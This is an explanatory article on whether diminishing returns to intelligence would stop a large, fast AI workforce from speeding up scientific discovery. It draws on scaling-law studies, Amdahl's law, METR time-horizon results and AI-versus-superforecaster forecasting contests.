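# Sublinear Returns to Intelligence and Whether a Very Large, Fast AI Could Still Speed Up Scientific Discovery

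## The claim, the reply and the terms of the dispute

Returns are sublinear when doubling the input less than doubles the output. In artificial intelligence (AI), the term belongs to an argument about how much the technology could speed up scientific discovery. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, stated the sceptics' main premise in February 2025. He wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence is approximately the logarithm of what goes into training and running it, such as computing power and data. On a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in resources raises intelligence by the same amount. Some researchers conclude that AI will get cleverer slowly and help science only modestly. Others reply that an AI need not be much cleverer than a good scientist to change the pace of research, because its owner can run millions of copies around the clock, at many times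 human speed, with robots doing the laboratory work. Altman sides with the second group. In the same essay he imagines a fairly junior AI co-worker, then a thousand of them, then a million, and he expects much faster scientific progress.

### Two claims about diminishing returns

People often conflate two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that ability grows sublinearly with compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. The second is that discovery grows sublinearly with ability, so a scientist, human or machine, who is twice as able makes less than twice as many discoveries.

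In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, the philosopher Toby Ord explains the compute claim using a chart of a model's scores in a mathematics contest for strong high-school students. The scores rise in a straight line as compute increases, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplies compute by the same factor. Steady gains in accuracy therefore need exponentially more compute.

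Some sublinear curves are less flat than that. Each tenfold increase in input multiplies output by a fixed factor under a power law but only adds a fixed amount under a logarithm. The table compares both with a linear return, with all three starting at 1.

| Input | Linear | Power law (square root) | Logarithmic (one unit per tenfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 2 |
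| 100 | 100 | 10 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 7 |

How much the logarithm matters depends on how much each step of ability increases discovery. Suppose ability rises one step with every tenfold increase in compute, so a millionfold increase raises it six steps. If each step adds one discovery a year, the total gain is six discoveries a year. If each step doubles the rate of discovery, the rate rises 64-fold. If each step multiplies the rate by ten, it rises a millionfold, as much as compute did. Intelligence has no natural unit for deciding which description is right, so we can infer very little from the statement that ability grows as the logarithm of compute until somebody specifies what a unit of ability accomplishes.

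Altman's third observation is that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", which means that value eventually grows faster than the compute needed to produce it. He therefore accepts the compute claim but rejects the discovery claim. He supports the logarithmic relationship between compute and intelligence with scaling laws, the measured curves that relate a model's performance to its resources. He offers no measurement of the super-exponential value, yet he uses it to argue that exponentially growing investment should continue, which OpenAI needs.

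In a 2026 essay on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith quotes several defenders of the opposite view. François Chollet, who specialises in measuring what AI can do, conjectures that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder rather than building a tower higher, because past a certain point nobody notices the difference. Chollet grants that machines will have better memory and faster processing, but thinks people already get most of that from their tools. The commentator Clifford Sosin argues that a better reasoner fills the gaps between known facts faster, but that finding new facts requires observation.

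Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, notes in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* that the best research scientist at an AI company appears to get far more out of the same computers than the median one. If extra ability stopped helping at around the level of a competent professional, that gap should be small. The gap is therefore some evidence against returns levelling off that early, at least in AI research. It is much weaker evidence about returns above the human range, where there is nobody to compare, and Redwood Research thinks returns could plausibly fall off steeply just beyond that range.

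Smith thinks Chollet may be right about individual minds, but that the gains from AI could still be huge. He imagines a rare-earth refinery that records everything its workers do, through smart glasses, gloves and sensors around the plant. An AI searches the recordings, suggests small changes to the process, keeps those that work and tries again. This doesn't require genius, only a great deal of data and the ability to go through it quickly, which computers have long had.

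### What "very large and fast" means

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is strongest on tasks that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. The AI in the reply to Altman's logarithm combines the speed and collective forms, and the quality of its thinking need only match that of a good professional.

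A fast mind can do a team's work by taking the jobs in turn, but adding people does not always substitute for speed. In the guide's example of looking up a fact on the internet, a person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one.

A week has 168 hours and a standard working week has 40, so a machine that runs continuously works 4.2 times an employee's hours. If it also thinks 50 times as fast as a person, one copy does 4.2 × 50 = 210 working years of thought in a calendar year.

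That calculation is correct only if the 50 measures thinking speed alone. Redwood Research also uses a factor of 50, for the AIs that might first take over AI research completely, but gets it by multiplying 3 for working all hours, 5 for raw speed, 2 for better coordination, and 2 for varying the compute per task or handing work to a cheaper, faster model. The product is 60, which it rounds down to 50. This 50 already includes nights and weekends, so multiplying it by 4.2 would count them twice. If only the raw speed of 5 is multiplied by 4.2, a copy that never stops does 21 working years of work a year. All of these factors are guesses, as the author says.

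Redwood Research supposes 20,000 copies running at that 50-fold speed, which equals the labour of a million researchers. It also guesses at the effect of further increases in effective compute, a measure that counts a better algorithm as if it were extra hardware. Each tenfold increase might bring three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed, and a rise in quality like moving from 20th best in a profession to best. Tripling the copies with every tenfold increase is close to the square-root column of the table. The strongest numerical point in the reply's favour is therefore that the workforce can grow much faster than ability, even if ability climbs only logarithmically.

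Some of the workforce already exists. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks that AI could already do. It put the output of GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, at 19 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5's output would match that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed far more tokens than a person would, by this measure, to finish software jobs of known length, and counting by finished jobs gave between 2.4 and 24 million workers. The estimate is rough, with a final range of 400,000 to 300 million. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had risen 4.6-fold in a year.

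Actual use inside a laboratory is far more modest. OpenAI put its research organisation at 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August 2026, and people still set the priorities and judged the results. Fortune (2026) reported this as three days of research output, but OpenAI described it as effort. The difference matters because a thousand agents can put a lot of effort into the same idea.

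In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) argues mainly from the risk of duplicated work. A factory that doubles everything it has can at worst make the same goods twice, but a research team that does so may write the same paper twice, and the second copy is worth nothing. Copies of one model are especially prone to this because they share their biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He also sees an advantage over human teams, since new copies start with everything the old ones know and can exchange code and experiment logs without years of training. He expects a large but limited one-off jump in how many researchers can usefully work at once.

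### Throughput and turnaround time

Even a workforce that duplicates no work has to wait for results. Throughput is the number of experiments a laboratory finishes in a given period, and turnaround time is how long one experiment takes from start to result. A laboratory can increase throughput fairly directly by spending money. If it grows cells for two weeks at a time, it can buy more incubators and grow ten thousand dishes at once, but each dish will still take two weeks.

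To an AI that thinks 50 times faster than a person and never stops, those two weeks are worth eight working years of thought. In a passage that Milan (2024) reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*, Bostrom describes a more extreme case. A mind running at 10,000 times human speed watches a friend's teacup fall to the carpet over several hours, and meanwhile orders a new cup, reads a couple of papers and takes a nap. Such a mind could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, provided the thesis did not depend on growing cultures in a lab. Large physical devices respond slowly however fast the computer that controls them, which Sandberg (2018) gives as one reason why machinery does not keep up with faster thought.

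Running more dishes at once can replace some of the waiting between experiments, but only up to a point. Suppose a project involves a series of choices with ten options each, and a scientist normally settles one choice per round. Ten thousand dishes can hold every combination of four choices (10 × 10 × 10 × 10), so one big round replaces four small ones. Replacing five rounds takes a hundred thousand dishes, and replacing ten takes ten billion. The number of rounds saved grows only as the logarithm of the number of dishes, even though the scientist's intelligence is held fixed. Good judgement helps a great deal, since nobody has to test the combinations that a competent biologist would rule out. But the method also assumes that the scientist can list the options in advance, and in much research the result of one experiment suggests the next.

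Trammell finds the same obstacle in factories and in computing. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Training an AI model also involves calculations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more training runs side by side, but only faster chips or other technical advances shorten each run. Better tools can reduce turnaround time. An accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once, and better robots might rebuild the factory sooner. But somebody must first develop those tools, at the pace that current tools allow.

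Progress can be fast even if each round of work takes a fixed time, because each round may achieve more than the one before. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works this out for AI systems that design their successors. He calls the time from one system to the next the generation time. If the generation time cannot fall towards zero, capability cannot become infinite by a finite date, however large the improvement in each generation, but it can still grow faster than exponentially for a while.

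### Amdahl's law

A formula from computer engineering, which Gene Amdahl's work of 1967 inspired, puts a number on the waiting. Let *f* be the share of a project's time that goes into work an AI can accelerate, and *S* the factor by which that work gets faster. Then

speed-up of the whole project = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*S*)

If a 100-week project consists of 60 weeks of thinking and 40 weeks of experiments, with no overlap, thinking ten times faster cuts the total to 46 weeks, a speed-up of about 2.2 times. Thinking 50 times faster cuts it to just over 41 weeks, a speed-up of about 2.4 times. Infinitely fast thinking would still leave the 40 weeks of experiments, so the project would finish 2.5 times sooner. Experiments become the bottleneck, the step that limits the pace once the others are fast, and thinking ten times faster already saves 54 of the 60 weeks that faster thinking could save.

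In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, the turbulence researcher Karthik Duraisamy (2025) applies the formula across the sciences. He estimates that perhaps 90% of the delay in pure mathematics is intellectual work AI could take over, which would limit the speed-up to a factor of ten. For commercial aviation, which involves prototypes, flight tests, regulators and fleets to replace, he guesses 30%, which lowers the limit to about 1.4. These shares are one engineer's judgement, not measurements, but they show how demanding large forecasts are. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested AI might fit a century of biology into ten years. For that to happen, no more than a tenth of the present delay could remain.

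The law describes one project with a fixed plan. A laboratory with spare equipment could start fifty such projects together, and its yearly output would then rise much more than 2.5-fold even though each project still took 40 weeks. The plan can also change, and Duraisamy concedes that the shares may shift once AI passes some threshold. If a better scientist could reach the same answer in the 100-week project with half as many experiments, the floor would drop from 40 weeks to 20, and the greatest possible speed-up would double to five. Faster thinking alone could not do that under the old plan, so a modest gain in ability may help a project that is waiting on its experiments more than an enormous gain in speed would.

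## Language models: how much ability more compute has bought

A better scientist could shorten a project that is waiting on its experiments, so it matters how much compute a gain in ability takes. Most of the evidence comes from large language models, which learn by predicting the next token of text. Developers have trained them on amounts of compute that differ by many factors of ten and measured the results. Most of these results support the claim that ability grows sublinearly with compute, but they differ widely on how sublinearly, largely because they are based on different measures of ability.

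### The scaling law of 2020

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured the loss of many models, a number that shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss fell as a power law when compute rose:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Halving the loss therefore takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 times as much compute, or about a million times. In the chart that accompanied the law, the loss fell from 6 to 3 as compute increased a millionfold.

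Toby Ord's January 2025 essay for Forethought uses the scaling law to work out what resources a given accuracy requires. If accuracy is defined as one divided by loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) as the 13th, and the amount of text as the 11th. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it requires grow that steeply. GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. In most fields, people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources. Ord thinks better algorithms have not changed this pattern, because they divide the compute required by a constant and leave the exponent the same. The paradox he describes is that AI has improved impressively each year despite improving poorly relative to the compute used.

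Loss is an odd yardstick, though. Writers often have several reasonable words to choose from, so even a perfect predictor would sometimes be wrong, and loss can never reach zero. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a later version of the law that includes this floor:

loss = 1070 × compute^(−0.155) + 1.7

Under this formula, a model with a loss of 3 could never halve it, because 1.5 is below the floor of 1.7. But the avoidable part of the loss, the part above that floor, halves each time compute rises about 90-fold. Ord concludes from the same later research that scaling is even worse than in 2020, which is correct for total loss. The problem looks much less severe if only avoidable loss matters.

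Gundlach and colleagues are nevertheless pessimistic about large budgets. They compare a company whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold a year with a developer who always spends $1,000. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms. The company's model has lower loss, and by their calculations the gap widens for a little more than three years and then shrinks, because the company pays more for each further reduction in the little avoidable loss that remains. They concede that this applies to models learning from a fixed body of human text. It may not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, so it can pick up skills the text never contained.

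### What compute buys in exam scores

Users care more about right answers than about loss. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. After separating out the effects of release date and developer, they found that ten times the training compute added 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer, multiplying the odds by 2.2. That would raise a model's score from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%. Doubling the odds of a right answer on this exam therefore takes less than eight times the compute.

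The gains from more compute seem to shrink as models get larger. Mertens and colleagues split the 122 models from the main developers into two halves by size. Ten times as much compute tripled the odds among the smaller models but multiplied them by only 1.6 among the larger ones. However, each half contains just 61 models, and the training compute of the largest commercial models is partly guesswork.

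Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Between Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of the sample, and GPT-4.5, the best in the last, the score rose from 30% to 85% and training compute rose about 5,000-fold. Algorithmic progress shared across the industry was equivalent to a further 7.5-fold increase in compute. They warn that progress at the frontier may slow significantly if compute stops growing so fast.

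They left out reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before answering, because they had no data on how much compute these models use while running. This is a serious gap, as reasoning models account for much of the progress since late 2024. But these models did not bring a sudden leap. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, from August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research noted that developers had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

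### IQ points per order of magnitude

Exam scores stop at 100%, so they can't measure how far future models might improve. One estimate from 2026 uses the IQ scale instead, with a gain of about 50 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute.

The derivation begins with item response theory, the statistical method behind some intelligence tests. The chance that a person answers a question correctly follows an S-shaped curve as IQ rises. Raising that chance from 10% to 90% takes 25 to 70 or more IQ points, and the estimate uses 50 as a typical width. AI scores on a benchmark, or standard test, follow a similar curve over time. They typically go from below 10% to above 90% in about a year, during which effective compute grows about tenfold. If the two curves are equally wide, 50 IQ points correspond to a tenfold increase in effective compute.

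These widths are rough, and the estimate ranges from 25 to 100 IQ points for each tenfold increase in compute. At 50 points, going from IQ 100 to IQ 1,000 would take 18 orders of magnitude more compute, compared with nine at 100 points and 36 at 25. Training compute rose by less than four orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

Critics object that the AI curves get their shape from benchmark design. Designers don't publish tests that models already pass, they mix easy and hard questions so that a test will last, and every score has to flatten as it nears 100%. The curves might therefore look much the same whether AI was improving quickly or slowly. Defenders answer that the curves are symmetrical and similar in width only when compute is on a logarithmic scale. That is a good reason to use that scale, but it doesn't show how many IQ points a curve corresponds to.

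Other evidence suggests that each order of magnitude of compute is worth fewer than 50 IQ points. According to figures from Mertens and colleagues, going from 10% to 90% on MMLU-Pro takes about 5.6 orders of magnitude more compute. If that improvement were worth 50 IQ points, each order of magnitude would be worth only nine. Nine is probably too low, because scores on an exam with questions of mixed difficulty rise more gradually with compute than the success rate on any single question. Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project gives models IQ questions that it tries to keep out of their training data. Scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by the middle of 2026, which is 15 to 20 points a year and so roughly the same per order of magnitude.

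Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research gives a similar estimate of 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, which he presents as a guess. That would be 18 IQ points, at 15 points per standard deviation. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5 and scored about one standard deviation higher on exams that people also take, but the gain varied a lot by subject. It was 0.5 on the SAT and 1.9 on a calculus exam. Greenblatt also cites two higher estimates, with ranges that include 50 points. The Go program AlphaGo Zero seems to have gained 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase, and the correlation between human brain size and IQ suggests 2 to 6, though he gives the brain comparison little weight.

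Models are also much better at some things than others, so an overall score can understate their best abilities. Differences in how many IQ points a given increase in compute adds matter less than the scale's upper limit. Too few people score above about 145 to calibrate the scale beyond that point, so nobody can say what a mind with an IQ of 300 could do.

### Longer tasks

Research involves long chains of steps, and a small gain in accuracy can greatly lengthen the chain that a model can finish. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, one step's result doesn't affect the next, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of finishing *n* steps is then *p*^*n*, and the length at which the model has even odds is

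*H* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with even odds |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

If a model's accuracy on each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, a test of single steps shows a gain of less than one percentage point, but the model can finish a task ten times as long with the same chance of success. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relationship in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests make progress look slower than it is.

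However, the formula only converts error rates into task lengths, so the gain from compute still depends on how much it reduces errors. If steps behaved like MMLU-Pro questions, ten times the compute would divide the error rate by about 2.2 once errors were rare, making the longest feasible task about 2.2 times as long. A million times the compute would make it about 114 times as long. Measured by task length, the returns to compute can therefore be better than logarithmic, though still less than linear.

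Sinha and colleagues also tested the assumptions. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes themselves, and making the models bigger did not prevent this.

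Researchers measured how many additions a model could do in one go with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the simple formula, those lengths correspond to about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8% accuracy per step, differences that would hardly show up on an ordinary exam. Research is much less tidy than addition, because a plan can go wrong in many ways and a careful worker can also go back and correct an error.

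Software work is a more realistic test. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that by March 2026 the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but METR had so few long tasks left that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

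METR has since added longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

A task length that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. In January 2025 Ord, citing Epoch AI, put the growth of effective compute at about 12-fold a year. If that rate still held, task length would now be growing almost in proportion to effective compute. The older trend, which Greenblatt put at one doubling every 210 days, is 3.3-fold a year, close to the square root of 12. By this measure, returns to compute have been somewhere between a square root and linear, much better than the logarithmic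 returns the sceptics assume. The comparison is crude because developers were also moving compute into reinforcement learning during this period. That shift may have sped up progress temporarily, and it cannot continue once reinforcement learning takes up most of the compute.

The doubling time of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

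A 50% chance of success is also too unreliable for most purposes. If errors occurred at a constant rate, a model with a 50% chance of completing a 40-hour task would have an 80% chance on a task of about 13 hours and a 99% chance on one of about 35 minutes. Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's scale with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. The gap is too large to ignore, though some requests at work may be impossible for anyone, which would exaggerate it.

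Models are weakest where success is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. More compute has improved models' ability to do long programming tasks at a good rate, but we know much less about how much it has improved their ability to choose a research question.

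### When compute stops growing so fast

Logarithmic returns look like steady progress as long as compute grows exponentially, because tenfold growth each year raises ability by one equal step a year. This resolves most of Ord's paradox. He used Epoch AI's estimates that training compute grew fourfold a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Multiplied together, these give the 12-fold annual growth in effective compute, which is a little more than one step a year.

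Chip supply is now growing more slowly than that. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The largest training runs can grow faster than chip sales only temporarily, by taking a bigger share of the chips. The table shows how long one tenfold increase in compute would take at several growth rates. The 1.4-fold rate is the yearly improvement in chips per dollar that Gundlach and colleagues assume, so it describes a developer whose budget has stopped growing.

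| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Time for a tenfold rise in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 11 months |
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 14 months |
| 1.4-fold | 3-fold | 19 months |
| 1.4-fold | none | 6.8 years |

If compute growth slowed to the current growth rate of chip sales, each step would be delayed by only about three months. Even if the compute budget were frozen, progress would continue at more than half its former pace, provided that algorithms kept improving as before. They might not, because researchers need large computers to find out which algorithms work at scale, but AI systems may also take over more of that research and speed it up. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)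 reported no strong diminishing returns so far. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Spending cannot grow exponentially for long. With chips and algorithms held fixed, a developer whose last training run cost $1 billion would pay $10 billion, then $100 billion, then $1 trillion for the next three steps, and each step would leave less room to spend more. Ord thinks developers were still right to be excited by the scaling laws, because they had a lot of room to increase spending and the possible rewards were enormous.

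### Smarter, faster or more numerous

A developer can also use extra compute to run more copies of a model, or to run each copy faster. Under the rule that Gundlach and colleagues use, training a model ten times as large takes about 100 times the compute. With ten times the training compute, a developer can therefore train a model about three times as large, and each copy takes about three times as much compute to run. If the developer also has ten times the hardware for running models, it can run ten times as many copies of the old model as before, or about three times as many copies of the new one.

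Greenblatt's split also triples the number of copies with each tenfold increase. He calculates what would happen to his starting workforce of 20,000 copies after an increase of six orders of magnitude, his median guess for the first year after AI fully takes over AI research.

| | At the start | After a millionfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed, compared with a person | 50 times | 200 times |
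| Labour, in human equivalents | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Ability | just below the best people | about 6 standard deviations above them |

When effective compute grows a millionfold, labour grows 4,000-fold, somewhat more than the square root would give, and speed grows only fourfold. Greenblatt includes extra copies partly because some jobs split up easily and gain little from cleverer workers. For such jobs, developers can largely avoid the poor returns on ability by using extra compute to run more copies instead of making the model more capable.

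Running more copies of a model is a poor substitute for using a more capable one on a single hard task. When Sinha and colleagues had a model attempt the additions several times and took a majority vote, the length of the task it could finish increased only marginally. Repeated attempts help more when there is a verifier, which is any procedure that can tell whether a proposed answer is right, because then only one attempt has to succeed. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 97% of the time.

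In practice, a model's attempts at the same task are far from independent. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A few more copies, with a verifier to pick out correct answers, would have solved many of the tasks with mixed results. On the tasks that GPT-5 always failed, thousands of copies would probably have failed too, however fast they ran.

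## Elections and weather: whether ability runs into a ceiling

More compute has made AI systems more capable, but further gains would matter little if there were a ceiling on what ability can achieve. Forecasting is a good place to look for such a ceiling because part of the future is unpredictable and anyone can score a forecast once the event has happened.

### Two arguments for a ceiling

In posts from March 2026, which Noahpinion reproduces, François Chollet compares intelligence to a ball that can only get so round. He argues that intelligence has a maximum because a mind turns information into skill and can't get more out of the information than it contains. He accepts that even clever people fall short of the maximum, but he thinks they are close.

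A bent coin illustrates such a maximum. Suppose someone has seen 100 tosses and wants to know how often the coin lands heads. The best estimate from those tosses alone has a typical error of about 5 percentage points, while a careless reasoner who ignores half the tosses has an error of about 7. More intelligence can't reduce the error below about 5 points, but ten thousand tosses would bring it down to half a point.

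Even where ability has a maximum, people may not be very close to it, and in chess they weren't. When a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn advantage for the human was enough to reverse the result. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, the best programs can now give top players an advantage of about 2.4 pawns.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think chess is unusual. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that many real-world tasks have a high irreducible error, the part of an outcome that no forecaster can predict, and that trained people are already near that limit. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, makes the idea exact. It is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and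 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance *q* and a forecaster says *p*, then

expected score = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

Only the second term depends on the forecaster. For an event with a true chance of 70%, a perfect forecaster can expect a score of 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% can expect 0.22, and so could improve by only 0.01 on average.

The weak point of the argument is the "true chance", which depends on what the forecaster can know. Once people have voted, the result of an election is settled, and someone who could see inside the ballot boxes would make no error. Error is therefore irreducible only for a forecaster with a given set of information. Narayanan and Kapoor still use the argument to make a testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as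 elections.

### AI against expert forecasters

Two sets of contests bear on that prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half of each system's score comes from "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The other half comes from "market" questions, which the institute takes from forecasting sites and from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability.

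AI systems overtook the general public on ForecastBench well before they approached the superforecasters. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the median member of the public fell from second place to 22nd in the year to October 2025. The best model then, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above them on market questions. The superforecasters still came first overall, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range* by the AI company Lightning Rod. They scored 69.3 on a scale where an uninformed guess scores 50 and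 a perfect forecast 100.

The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems that answered different questions two years later. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and update them do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the comparison, but the institute also concedes that its adjustment gets less reliable with time.

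Good Judgment's other, more damaging objection is that GPT-4.5 may have done little except copy the market prices it was shown, since its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. *The copier line* tested all 527 forecasters on the tournament leaderboard against the market price and found that, as of 11 August 2026, none had beaten it by more than luck could explain. An AI that copies a market will look about as good as the people who trade there, whether or not ability has a ceiling at that level.

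Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares people and AI on the same questions at about the same time. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the contest of early 2026. Bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter, and ten of the site's best forecasters answered 99 of them. These experts had three days for each question. The bots had 90 minutes and could not see the experts' answers. Metaculus then combined the forecasts of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions and compared them with the experts' combined forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

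100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ experts' probability)

Both probabilities are those given to what actually happened, so a negative score means that the experts did better.

| Season | Bots' average score | Clear win for the experts? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
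| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the true outcome a probability 18% lower than the experts did. At −0.26, the difference is about 0.3%. These latest results are from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December. Four of the ten experts still individually beat every bot. The AI team did worse with more bots, scoring −12.08 with all 274. In the spring, a team of two to ten good bots had done somewhat better than the best bot alone, but larger teams included weaker bots.

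In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, for the first time. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, warns that such results are more like exhibition matches than strict tests. But he has changed his mind about AI, and says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. One of Preseen's bots read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. He still thinks AI has worse judgement than people, but that its speed and thoroughness make up for it. If he is right, the bots caught up in much the way defenders of large, fast AI would expect.

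### What happened in the 2026 elections

There is little direct evidence for elections. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared forecasts for 16 US Senate races as of the day before the November 2026 midterms. With one race still undecided, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and the prediction market Polymarket had 0.101. The comparison included no AI forecaster, and neither did the ranking of polling models and markets in Morris (2026), *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*.

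*I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms* (Wheeler, 2026) describes an informal test that did use AI. Ten chatbots read polls, betting markets and a forecasting model, and all ten correctly predicted that Democrats would win both the House and the Senate. When Wheeler took that material away, the chatbots were just as intelligent but had less information, and six of them said that Republicans would keep the Senate.

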